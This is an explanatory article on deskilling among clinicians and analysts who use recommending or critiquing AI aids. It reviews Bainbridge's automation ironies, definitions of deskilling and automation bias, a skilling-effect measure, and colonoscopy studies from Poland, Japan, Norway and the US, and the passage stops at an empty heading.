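# Deskilling of analysts and clinicians who work with recommending AI aids

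## What is deskilling, and how does a recommending aid differ from a critiquing one?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a machine or software has taken over part of the work. The concern is older than artificial intelligence. Engineers and psychologists encountered the problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where automatic controllers did most of the routine work and people handled whatever the controllers could not. The concern has returned with software that proposes diagnoses, marks suspicious areas on medical images or drafts an analyst's conclusions, because the people who use it are usually also the ones who must manage when it is wrong or unavailable.

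### The problem Bainbridge described

Bainbridge (1983), who studied industrial process control, pointed out in the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* that designers who think of the human operator as unreliable automate everything they can, and so leave the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

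An operator who takes over control of a process needs both physical and mental skills. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Operators are also called to step in when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Mental skills also depend on practice, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result.

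Bainbridge also described a handicap unrelated to skill loss. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly intervene has no time to do this, so even a fully skilled one would start badly. A clumsy takeover is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of lost skill.

She also doubted that people could do the monitoring. Nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. And if the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, the operator has no good way to check it. Her remark about generations has held up particularly well. She observed that the people monitoring the automated plants of 1983 were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors would never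 have.

Bainbridge's evidence for this was indirect. The studies of manual control that she cited compared experienced with inexperienced operators and did not follow the same operators as they practiced less. Her case about mental skill rests on general findings about memory. The argument has nonetheless shaped the field. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrowed her title, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her by late 2016 and concluded that the problems remained unresolved. Citation counts measure the argument's influence, but establishing whether a particular skill fades requires studies that measure that skill.

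Bainbridge wrote mostly about operators who watch a machine act, but she saw the same difficulty where a computer only gives advice. Someone who follows advice, she argued, reacts more slowly than someone who can work out the sequence of actions alone, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". The current worry about AI that proposes answers extends that remark.

### Lost skills, missing skills and errors made with the aid on

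"Deskilling" has two meanings that writers often confuse. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, give both: a fall in the level of skill that a task requires, and the gradual erosion of a clinician's own reasoning. A job can become easier without the people in it becoming less able. Bainbridge used the first meaning when she described "deskilled" workers who insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status their work no longer justified. The second meaning is the one that matters for anyone who must take over from a machine.

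Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because an aid was there from the start. It is harder to spot than deskilling because the learner has no earlier, better score to compare with. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) add mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up plausible errors from the software and believes they are correct. They cite direct clinical evidence for deskilling and a randomised trial for mis-skilling, but only a conceptual model of the risk for never-skilling among clinical trainees. Never-skilling matters if someone will later have to fall back on the missing skill, but it is not always harmful. Tsim and colleagues repeat the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread, never learned to operate without it, and do not need to.

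Deskilling and never-skilling both appear in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the aid switched off. The skill most at risk is generative skill, the ability to produce an answer from raw material rather than judge one that somebody else offers. A doctor might still pick the right diagnosis from a list but no longer be able to write the list, and performance with the aid on cannot reveal this loss. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, also argues that good aided performance may hide poor learning, because the effort the aid removes can be what makes learning last.

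Automation bias, unlike deskilling, is an error that a person makes while using the aid. Greengrass uses the standard names for its two forms: commission, when a person abandons a correct judgement to follow bad advice, and omission, when a person misses a problem because no alert appeared.

The distinction came up in the debate over a Polish study, in which endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths without AI after they had become used to working with it. Replying in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described automation bias as an acute failure of judgement at the bedside. They contrasted it with a slow process they call skill reallocation, in which clinicians get less practice at the part of the task that a tool reliably handles and turn their attention to other parts. They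 see no inherent harm in this, but consider it unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that staff need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

Researchers test for automation bias by having the aid give a wrong answer and seeing whether people follow it. To test for deskilling, they have to switch the aid off and see how well people work without it. Even a fully skilled doctor can show automation bias on the first morning with a new system. Severe deskilling can stay hidden for years if the system is usually right, because the doctor's results with the aid still look excellent.

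Deskilling and automation bias can still contribute to each other. Tsim and colleagues treat deskilling as the accumulated result of many acts of delegation, each perhaps reasonable, and attribute it to repeated automation bias. That seems too narrow, because accepting a correct answer gives a person no more practice than accepting a wrong one, so a skill could fade even under an aid that never made a mistake. It is easier to accept that deskilling increases automation bias, since people who can no longer work out an answer will find it harder to notice that the aid's answer is wrong.

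Van de Sande and colleagues write that meaningful human control requires teams that recognise when automation is misleading them and act on it. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and to schedule AI-off practice, in which staff do routine work or simulations with the system disabled. The same reasoning applies to target developers, the military analysts who identify, characterise and justify possible targets before a commander decides. If software proposes the targets, human control over force depends partly on whether these analysts can still build the case for a target, or see that there is none, without its help.

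### Four kinds of aid

Aids differ in what they leave for the person to do. An executing aid carries out the task itself. For example, an autopilot holds the aircraft's course and height while the pilot watches and stands ready to step in, which is almost exactly the situation Bainbridge describes.

A recommending aid gives its own answer first, and the person accepts, changes or rejects it. Bainbridge thought there was no point in having a computer give instructions to an operator who merely passes them on, since the computer could just as well control a more reliable device. The person therefore has to contribute by judging the recommendation, and no longer produces one in daily work.

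Cueing aids mark places worth looking at and leave the judgement to the person. The standard example is computer-aided detection (CADe) in colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera. The software takes over part of the search by drawing boxes around suspected polyps on the live screen, and the endoscopist decides what each one is and what to do about it. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may then spend less time scrutinising each frame and more time exposing the whole lining of the bowel and telling lesions apart, though this is an optimistic guess.

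With a critiquing aid, the person answers first and the system then points out errors or omissions in that answer. The idea is as old as Bainbridge's paper. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, presented ATTENDING, a program that took an anaesthetist's plan for a patient and discussed its risks and trade-offs. He contrasted it with programs that imitate a physician's decision-making and so tell physicians how to practise medicine. He named social, medical and medicolegal advantages. He did not list preserving skill among them, although he was already using the program experimentally to teach trainees.

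A current example is AI Consult, a tool used in primary care clinics in Nairobi and studied in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). The clinician types the patient's complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines into the electronic record. Each time the clinician leaves one of these fields, a language model reviews the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks an advisory the clinician may open or ignore, and red triggers a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

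The clinic network, Penda Health, needed several attempts to get the timing right. Its developers first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. If the check ran too early, the feedback wasn't yet useful. A critiquing aid thus works in a fairly narrow window, after the person has committed to an answer and before the answer has consequences.

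Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer there, credited the tool with helping her catch a whooshing sound in an infant's chest that she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed that the infant had a congenital heart defect. Njeri still listened to the chest herself and decided to refer the child.

Recommending and critiquing overlap. An AI Consult alert contains a suggested action as well as a reason, so a red pop-up is partly a recommendation that arrives late. Still, the order of events matters enough that designers build the two roles separately. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), for example, compares *RecommendAI*, which offers direct suggestions, with *ExtendAI*, which gives feedback on reasoning the user has already set out. Users found that *RecommendAI* took less effort and that *ExtendAI* made them more reflective.

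### One patient, two aids

A middle-aged patient might come to an emergency department with new chest pain. The possible causes include a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the main artery and acid reflux. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial whose two workflows show what a physician would do for such a patient with each kind of aid. The 70 physicians worked on written cases drawn from real patients, and both groups used the same customised version of GPT-4.

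In the AI-first workflow, the physician starts by pasting the whole case into the system. The system returns five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with supporting and opposing findings and seven suggested next steps. The physician reads this, questions the system if necessary, and then writes down three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and three next steps. A conscientious physician may think the case through before reading the list, but the workflow doesn't require it.

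In the AI-second workflow, the physician first works through the case without AI, using ordinary reference works and search engines. For the patient with chest pain, this means deciding which findings matter, thinking of the clot and the torn artery unprompted, asking what would tell them apart, and settling on a diagnosis and a plan. The physician then pastes in the case and these answers. The system produces its own list and a synthesis that shows where the two sets of answers agree and disagree, with criticism of each, and the physician decides whether to keep or revise the original answers.

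| Step | Recommending aid (AI first) | Critiquing aid (AI second) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and examine the patient | Physician | Physician |
| Pick out the findings that matter | Software, unless the physician repeats the work | Physician |
| Think of possible causes | Software; the physician may add to the list | Physician; the software may then add to the list |
| Weigh the evidence for and against each cause | Software drafts, physician checks | Physician drafts, software comments |
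| Choose a diagnosis and next steps | Physician, with a ranked list in view | Physician, who later keeps or revises the choice |
| Notice a gap in the reasoning | Physician, in the software's reasoning | Software first, in the physician's reasoning |

The last row shows a disadvantage of the critiquing aid. Greengrass argues that software may help clinicians see uncertainty but should never declare their reasoning adequate, because judging that is also a skill that clinicians must keep. The green tick in AI Consult comes close to such a declaration. People who know their work will be checked may check it less themselves, so a critiquing aid could protect their ability to produce an answer but weaken their habit of questioning it.

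The software in this trial also gave a full answer of its own alongside the critique, so the trial did not test critiquing alone. Everett and colleagues instructed the system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view, but they noticed that this view still appeared to influence its analysis. A system influenced in this way will miss some of the physician's mistakes.

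Physicians scored 85% on average with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was well within chance, even though they did very different amounts of the thinking. The AI-first group did score about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. All of these scores come from a single one-hour session, so they do not show how either workflow would affect a physician over a year.

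In the AI-second group, the 75% is the score of the physicians' first answers, before they consulted the AI. A hospital that used a critiquing aid would collect such answers every day and could check them for signs of declining skill, though people may try less hard on a first answer when they expect a correction.

### The skilling effect

Comparing a person's unaided score before and after a year with an aid seems the obvious way to measure deskilling. It can mislead in both directions, because people also change for other reasons: they gain experience, or the cases get harder. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a definition that deals with this. They call it the skilling effect at time t:

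λₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 0)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0)) ]

Here i stands for one of N people. The string of ones and zeros is that person's history with the aid, with 1 for each decision made with it and 0 for each made without it. D is the decision the person would make at time t after that history, and Y is how well it turns out, for instance whether the diagnosis is correct. The left-hand term describes someone who had the aid for every decision up to t and then lost it. The right-hand term describes the same person at the same moment if they had never used the aid. A negative λ suggests deskilling, and a positive λ suggests that people learned from working with the aid.

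Suppose a group of users scores 70 without the aid at the start and 66 without it a year later, while comparable colleagues who never had the aid go from 70 to 72. The users have lost 4 points, but the skilling effect is 66 − 72 = −6, because without the aid they would presumably have improved by 2 points too. If the colleagues had slipped to 68, the effect would be −2, and half of the users' decline would have some cause other than the aid. If the users had stayed at 70 while the colleagues rose to 72, the effect would also be −2, although the users had not got worse. A negative skilling effect can therefore include both skill that people lost and skill they failed to gain, and the starting scores are needed to tell them apart.

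Both groups start at 70 here, so subtracting their final scores is enough. When starting scores differ, the usual correction is to subtract one group's change from the other's, which in this example also gives (66 − 70) − (72 − 70) = −6.

Wang and Baiocchi define three companion measures of performance with the aid on. The immediate effect, δ, is the change in performance when someone first uses the aid. The habituation effect, Δ, is the change in aided performance after long use, and the global effect, τ, is the sum of the two. In the same example, if the users score 80 with the aid after a year, the global effect is 80 − 72 = +8, while the skilling effect is −6. An organisation that measured only the global effect would see an improvement, but its staff would do worse when the system failed than if it had never bought the system.

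The same person cannot both have used an aid and never have used it, so the skilling effect, λ, has to be estimated by comparing people. Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign decision-makers to several schedules: always aided, never aided, aid starting at staggered dates and aid ending at staggered dates. The skilling effect at any date is then the average result of those who have just lost the aid minus the average of those who have not yet had it. The method assumes that colleagues do not influence one another, which is doubtful in a hospital, and that the software stays the same throughout. Because of how λ is defined, the method also looks at the first decision after the aid is removed, when a person may do worse simply because a familiar screen has changed. Distinguishing that temporary disruption from lost skill would take repeated tests over the following days or weeks.

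Few studies have come near this standard. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published since January 2023, and only 51 examined whether the aid's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the aid was gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found, in randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, that those who had used AI help performed significantly worse without it and gave up more readily.

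## Did endoscopists become worse at finding adenomas without AI?

Endoscopists measured one another's performance long before they used AI, which is one reason colonoscopy has become the best-known clinical case of suspected deskilling. Their usual measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer in the years after the examination, so a lasting fall in the rate would matter to patients.

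The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is a rough measure of skill. Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient really has, so the rate cannot show what an endoscopist missed unless a colleague examines the same bowel again. It also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study that started the debate, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. And a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones. A falling ADR may therefore mean that endoscopists have become worse at finding adenomas, are examining different patients, or are in more of a hurry.

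### Four Polish centres, before and after

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) set off the debate. It covers patients who had diagnostic colonoscopies at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening, and each installed ENDO-AID, a CADe system made by Olympus, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, and diagnostic patients got whichever setting applied that day.

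The researchers used past records to compare unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was installed with those from roughly the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

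Before the AI software was installed, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A regression model that adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53–0.89), meaning the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after exposure to AI.

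The other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p=0.071). Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, were nearly unchanged at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of nearly half. The endoscopists found six cancers before installation and eight after.

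Budzyń and Romańczyk had expected a small effect at most. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, they said the size and consistency of the fall surprised them and pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

### What else changed that winter

Unaided detection is only part of the record, because the endoscopists also did 734 diagnostic colonoscopies with the software on.

| Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma | ADR |
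|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |
| After installation, all | 331 of 1,382 | 24.0% |

Even with AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before the software arrived, whereas earlier trials would predict an increase. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial of the same device with a relative gain in ADR of about 20%, which would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Working with AI may have weakened the endoscopists' own detection so much that the software made up for only part of the loss. Or something may have made adenomas rarer or harder to find throughout that winter, whether the software was on or off. The counts are consistent with either explanation. The 2.9-point difference between AI-on and AI-off days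 is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

The centres also became busier. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI was installed, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the rest of the year. The centres filled the free slots with diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The true rise was larger, because the second figure excludes the first 400 examinations after installation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a fuller schedule could have left the doctors with less time or more fatigue, either of which might lower detection even if AI had no effect.

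The obvious check on this would be withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument. Endoscopists who take longer find more adenomas. The Polish researchers had no data on withdrawal time and list this as a limitation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers this an important omission.

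Zhou was more worried that the two groups of patients differed. After installation, more of the patients were men (45.4% against 38.0%), the median age was 59 instead of 62, and the reasons for referral had shifted. The regression model adjusted for some of this, but crudely. It split age into two bands at 60 and divided the reasons for referral into alarm symptoms and everything else. Patients under surveillance after earlier polyps were therefore in the same category as patients with no recorded reason, who made up 35% of all patients before installation and 40% after.

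Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the odds ratio (0.70 unadjusted, 0.69 adjusted), which supports the study's finding. Detection also fell in all five referral categories, though not significantly in any one of them. The later group had a larger share of men, which should have raised the ADR, since men have more adenomas.

In patients with at least one detected adenoma, endoscopists found an average of 1.91 adenomas before the AI was installed and 1.92 after. If they had begun to overlook adenomas at random, they would have missed some in patients with several, and the average should have dropped. The steady average fits a change in patients slightly better than a change in attention, but the margin of error is about a third of an adenoma either way, so it is only a hint.

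The fall was also very uneven. Subtracting the study's earlier counts from its totals gives the following for each centre.

| Centre | Before installation | After installation, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

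The two centres that started highest account for most of the drop. Dividing the endoscopists by sex shows a similar pattern. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change well within chance. The women did about a quarter of the unaided colonoscopies after installation but account for roughly two thirds of the shortfall in patients found to have adenomas. The researchers suggest that people who start lower have less room to fall, and concede that the steep drops at the better centres could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain why the fall was uneven, but it doesn't explain well why the four centres fell as a group, since they weren't chosen for having had an unusually good autumn.

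In the first column of the table, all four centres contributed almost exactly 200 patients before installation. They contributed between 110 and 192 unaided patients afterwards. The uniform figure of 200 looks more like a quota than three months of ordinary work, and the article does not explain it. Zhou also found the selection of patients hard to follow, and could not tell whether every patient who had an unaided colonoscopy after installation had been assigned to it at random. If the centres did stop at about 200, part of the apparent rise in caseload would come from the sampling. That would somewhat weaken both the overwork explanation and the study's claim to have included everyone.

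Finally, the exposure to AI was short. The 19 endoscopists did 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, or about 39 each, plus some during the settling-in period. Over the same weeks they averaged about 34 unaided colonoscopies each, compared with about 42 in the earlier period. Each had already done thousands of colonoscopies, and they kept practising without the software. Osmani doubted that a true loss of skill could happen so fast and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead, which is close to Budzyń and Romańczyk's own phrase about behaviour. A change of habit would not be deskilling in the sense of a lost ability, but the patients examined at the time would be no better off than if skill had been lost.

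Budzyń and colleagues had anticipated most of these objections, listing eleven limitations, including the suspension of screening. Their main defence was that the short study window left little time for experienced doctors' performance to change for reasons unrelated to AI. In a later reply to letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and said that the field needed clinical studies to find out whether the effect was real. That description seems right because, although unaided detection fell in their sample, the design cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that happened at those centres between September and March.

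### When the comparison group may have slipped

The Polish team also concluded that if using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, randomised trials may overstate how much AI improves colonoscopy. Most of these trials assign each patient at random to a colonoscopy with or without AI, and often the same endoscopists do both. The trials treat the unaided colonoscopies as ordinary care, so any decline in the endoscopists' unaided performance would be counted as a benefit of AI.

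Their own figures illustrate this. A trial at the four centres that winter would have found that AI raised the ADR by 2.9 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the rate with AI was still 3.1 points below the previous autumn's 28.4%. The 6.0-point fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would be the skilling effect defined earlier, provided that the autumn rate is a fair estimate of how these endoscopists would have done that winter had they never used AI. It may well not be, given everything else that changed.

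Zhou thought the argument was hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the endoscopists who performed the unaided colonoscopies had already been working with AI. Zhou also cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with computer-aided detection and 36.7% without it. For deskilling to explain the whole difference, it would have had to lower the rate in the unaided groups by an average of eight percentage points.

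A better test compares endoscopists who have the software with others who have never had it. The US Veterans Health Administration came close to this when it equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with a CADe device. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes the results from more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control facilities. The device facilities therefore gained 4.9 percentage points relative to the controls, where the software could not have deskilled the endoscopists.

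This is less than the trials would predict, as the Polish hypothesis implies. But a simpler explanation is that doctors outside trials do not use the software consistently. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had worked with CADe and found that most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because the alerts distracted them. The American figures also combine colonoscopies with the device on and off, so they do not show how anyone performed unaided. Overall detection did rise after installation in the American figures, whereas it fell in the Polish ones.

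### Three years at one Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest follow-up so far, from January 2021 to December 2023. A single Japanese centre installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and distributed patients equally between the rooms. After exclusions and the matching of patients with similar characteristics, the study had 2,356 colonoscopies with CADe and 2,356 without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists carried them out.

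The researchers sorted the endoscopists by their ADR before the software arrived, into high detectors (25% or more) and low detectors (under 25%). They then followed each group with cumulative summation, a running total of how far each result lies above or below an expected level. A steady decline would have bent the curve downward. With CADe, both groups improved. Without it, the high detectors also kept improving, and the low detectors showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

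The set-up resembles the Polish one in that the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between aided and unaided work, though by room rather than by date, and for three years instead of three months. If exposure to CADe were enough to lower unaided detection, there should have been ample time for that to happen here.

The result is still weaker than it sounds. Endoscopists get better over three years for many reasons, and the study had no group that never used CADe, so unaided detection could have risen even if CADe made their skills worse. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports their own trial. The study also included only about 44 unaided colonoscopies per endoscopist over the whole period (2,356 among 53 endoscopists). The researchers enrolled fewer than 6,000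 of the nearly 19,000 patients who had a colonoscopy, partly because they left out anyone whom a novice had examined.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists, but noted that it came from one centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial misdescribes the Polish study. It says the drop was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the steepest falls were at the centres with the best results. It also says the drop came after CADe was withdrawn, but the Polish centres were still using the software on other days.

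*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter published in February, takes a different view of the Japanese data. It cites a supplementary table in which the group without CADe had significantly more adenomas of 6–9 mm, more of 10 mm or larger, more with high-grade dysplasia (cells that are close to cancer) and more invasive cancers. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that CADe draws endoscopists' attention to trivial lesions at the expense of dangerous ones. It argues that ADR has been a good guide to cancer prevention because it reflects how carefully someone inspects the whole bowel. If software adds tiny adenomas to the count without the endoscopist taking any more care, ADR could rise while protection against cancer stays the same or gets worse.

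The general point about ADR is strong. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, also found that the extra adenomas in the CADe group were mostly diminutive, and that advanced adenomas were about equally common in both groups. The claim that CADe makes endoscopists miss cancers is much less secure. The letter-writers cite very low p-values as evidence against chance, but selection is the likelier problem. The Japanese patients were not randomised, and a modest tendency to send worrying cases to rooms without CADe would be enough to produce a difference like this. Matching removes only recorded differences. Randomised trials also do not show this pattern. Zhou cites 22 studies with more than 19,000 patients in which endoscopists found advanced growths slightly more often with CADe (12.7%) than without it (11.5%).

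The letter therefore does not show that the Japanese endoscopists lost any skill, and it supports the view that they remained good at finding serious disease without AI.

The ADR also leaves out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer and are harder to see. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov noted that CADe does little to improve detection of these lesions, even where it helps with adenomas. The Polish researchers had excluded them to measure ADR the same way as the older research linking it to cancer. In their reply, they agreed that deskilling might be worse for serrated lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort, but they had no data to test this.

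### Taking the software away in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The six experienced endoscopists had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the seven less experienced ones had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies during the study.

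The outcome was PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than the ADR. Norway's national registry records the findings needed to calculate it, and they are available immediately because no laboratory has to examine the tissue. PDR-5 tracks the ADR reasonably well and covers serrated lesions, but it depends on the endoscopist's own estimate of size and excludes polyps under 5 mm, which make up most of the additional polyps found with CADe.

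| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Less experienced (7) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

The less experienced endoscopists found more adenomas with the software on. Without it, their detection rate was still higher than at the start, but by then they were seeing older patients and fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists find fewer polyps. A model that adjusted for differences between individual endoscopists, but not for this change in patients, gave an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79–1.34) between the first phase and the last, which is practically no change. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so this group provides little evidence of lasting effects in either direction.

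The experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial are the relevant comparison for the Polish group. Their odds ratio after CADe was removed, compared with before it was introduced, was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size. But the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. At a starting rate of 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall to about 23%, so a lasting loss of up to about five points is still possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect an increase of five points, not to rule out a decrease. Detection rates fell for three of the six experienced endoscopists and rose for the other three. One went from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second did only 47 colonoscopies in the last phase.

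Pedersen's team, which includes Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, proposed a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish endoscopists did their unaided colonoscopies during a period when they were using CADe on other days, whereas the Norwegians did theirs after the software had been permanently removed. Detection might therefore drop while endoscopists alternate between working with and without AI, and recover once they work without it all the time.

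Neither the Norwegian nor the Polish study can confirm this. The Norwegian endoscopists did no unaided colonoscopies during the CADe phase, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse on days without it, and the Polish study did not follow its endoscopists after the software was removed. Only the Japanese study measured unaided work during long-term use of CADe, and it found no drop, which counts against the idea. A direct test would randomly assign days with and without CADe, then remove it for several months, and compare the endoscopists with a similar group that never had it.

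A temporary drop would also be a concern, because endoscopists can lose access to the software while they are in the habit of using it, either when it fails or when they work in a clinic that has not bought it. If they need several weeks to recover full alertness, they would be at their worst immediately after losing access.

The Norwegian result may also reflect how little the experienced endoscopists relied on the software. Their detection did not improve with CADe on, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some were averse to it. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 endoscopists, and none relied on CADe alone to find polyps. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, those in mid-career used it as a backup, and most of the oldest had switched it off. If many experienced doctors treat the alerts as a nuisance, three or four months of using the software would probably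 not do much harm.

### Where endoscopists look

The most direct evidence of changed behaviour comes from a laboratory study. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 21 people (10 novices and 11 experienced participants) the same 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with CADe boxes and once without. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each, and the other twelve contained only false alarms.

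The software marked polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds. Participants took 2.97 seconds without it and 2.90 seconds with its boxes on screen, and they found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way. But with CADe they mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six videos instead of four, and their eyes travelled a median of 232.68 cm instead of 248.86 cm, about 6.5% less. The reduction was about 11% in the videos without polyps, where people would be searching the whole time. Troya and colleagues suspected that the participants had let their gaze settle while they waited for a box to appear. Levartovsky and Kopylov made the same point more bluntly in their letter, saying that endoscopists end up looking for markings instead of polyps.

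How much this matters for patients is uncertain. Where endoscopists look does seem to affect what they find. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes the EYE-SIGHT trial, in which researchers randomised 400 patients to usual colonoscopy or to colonoscopy with eye-tracking feedback for the endoscopist. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with the feedback and 39.2% without. But feedback on gaze is a much larger intervention than a 6.5% change in eye movement, and in Troya's experiment the shorter eye travel did not cause anyone to miss polyps.

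More importantly for deskilling, Troya measured the narrower gaze while the software was on. The participants knew before each session whether they would have boxes, and they searched more widely without them. The experiment does not show that the narrower gaze persists when the boxes are removed after months of use. The clips were also short, and a real examination involves steering the instrument and cleaning the bowel as well as watching a screen. A Dutch group has since registered a study of 52 participants who wore eye trackers during live colonoscopies with and without CADe. Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, lists it as complete.

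### Learning with the software on

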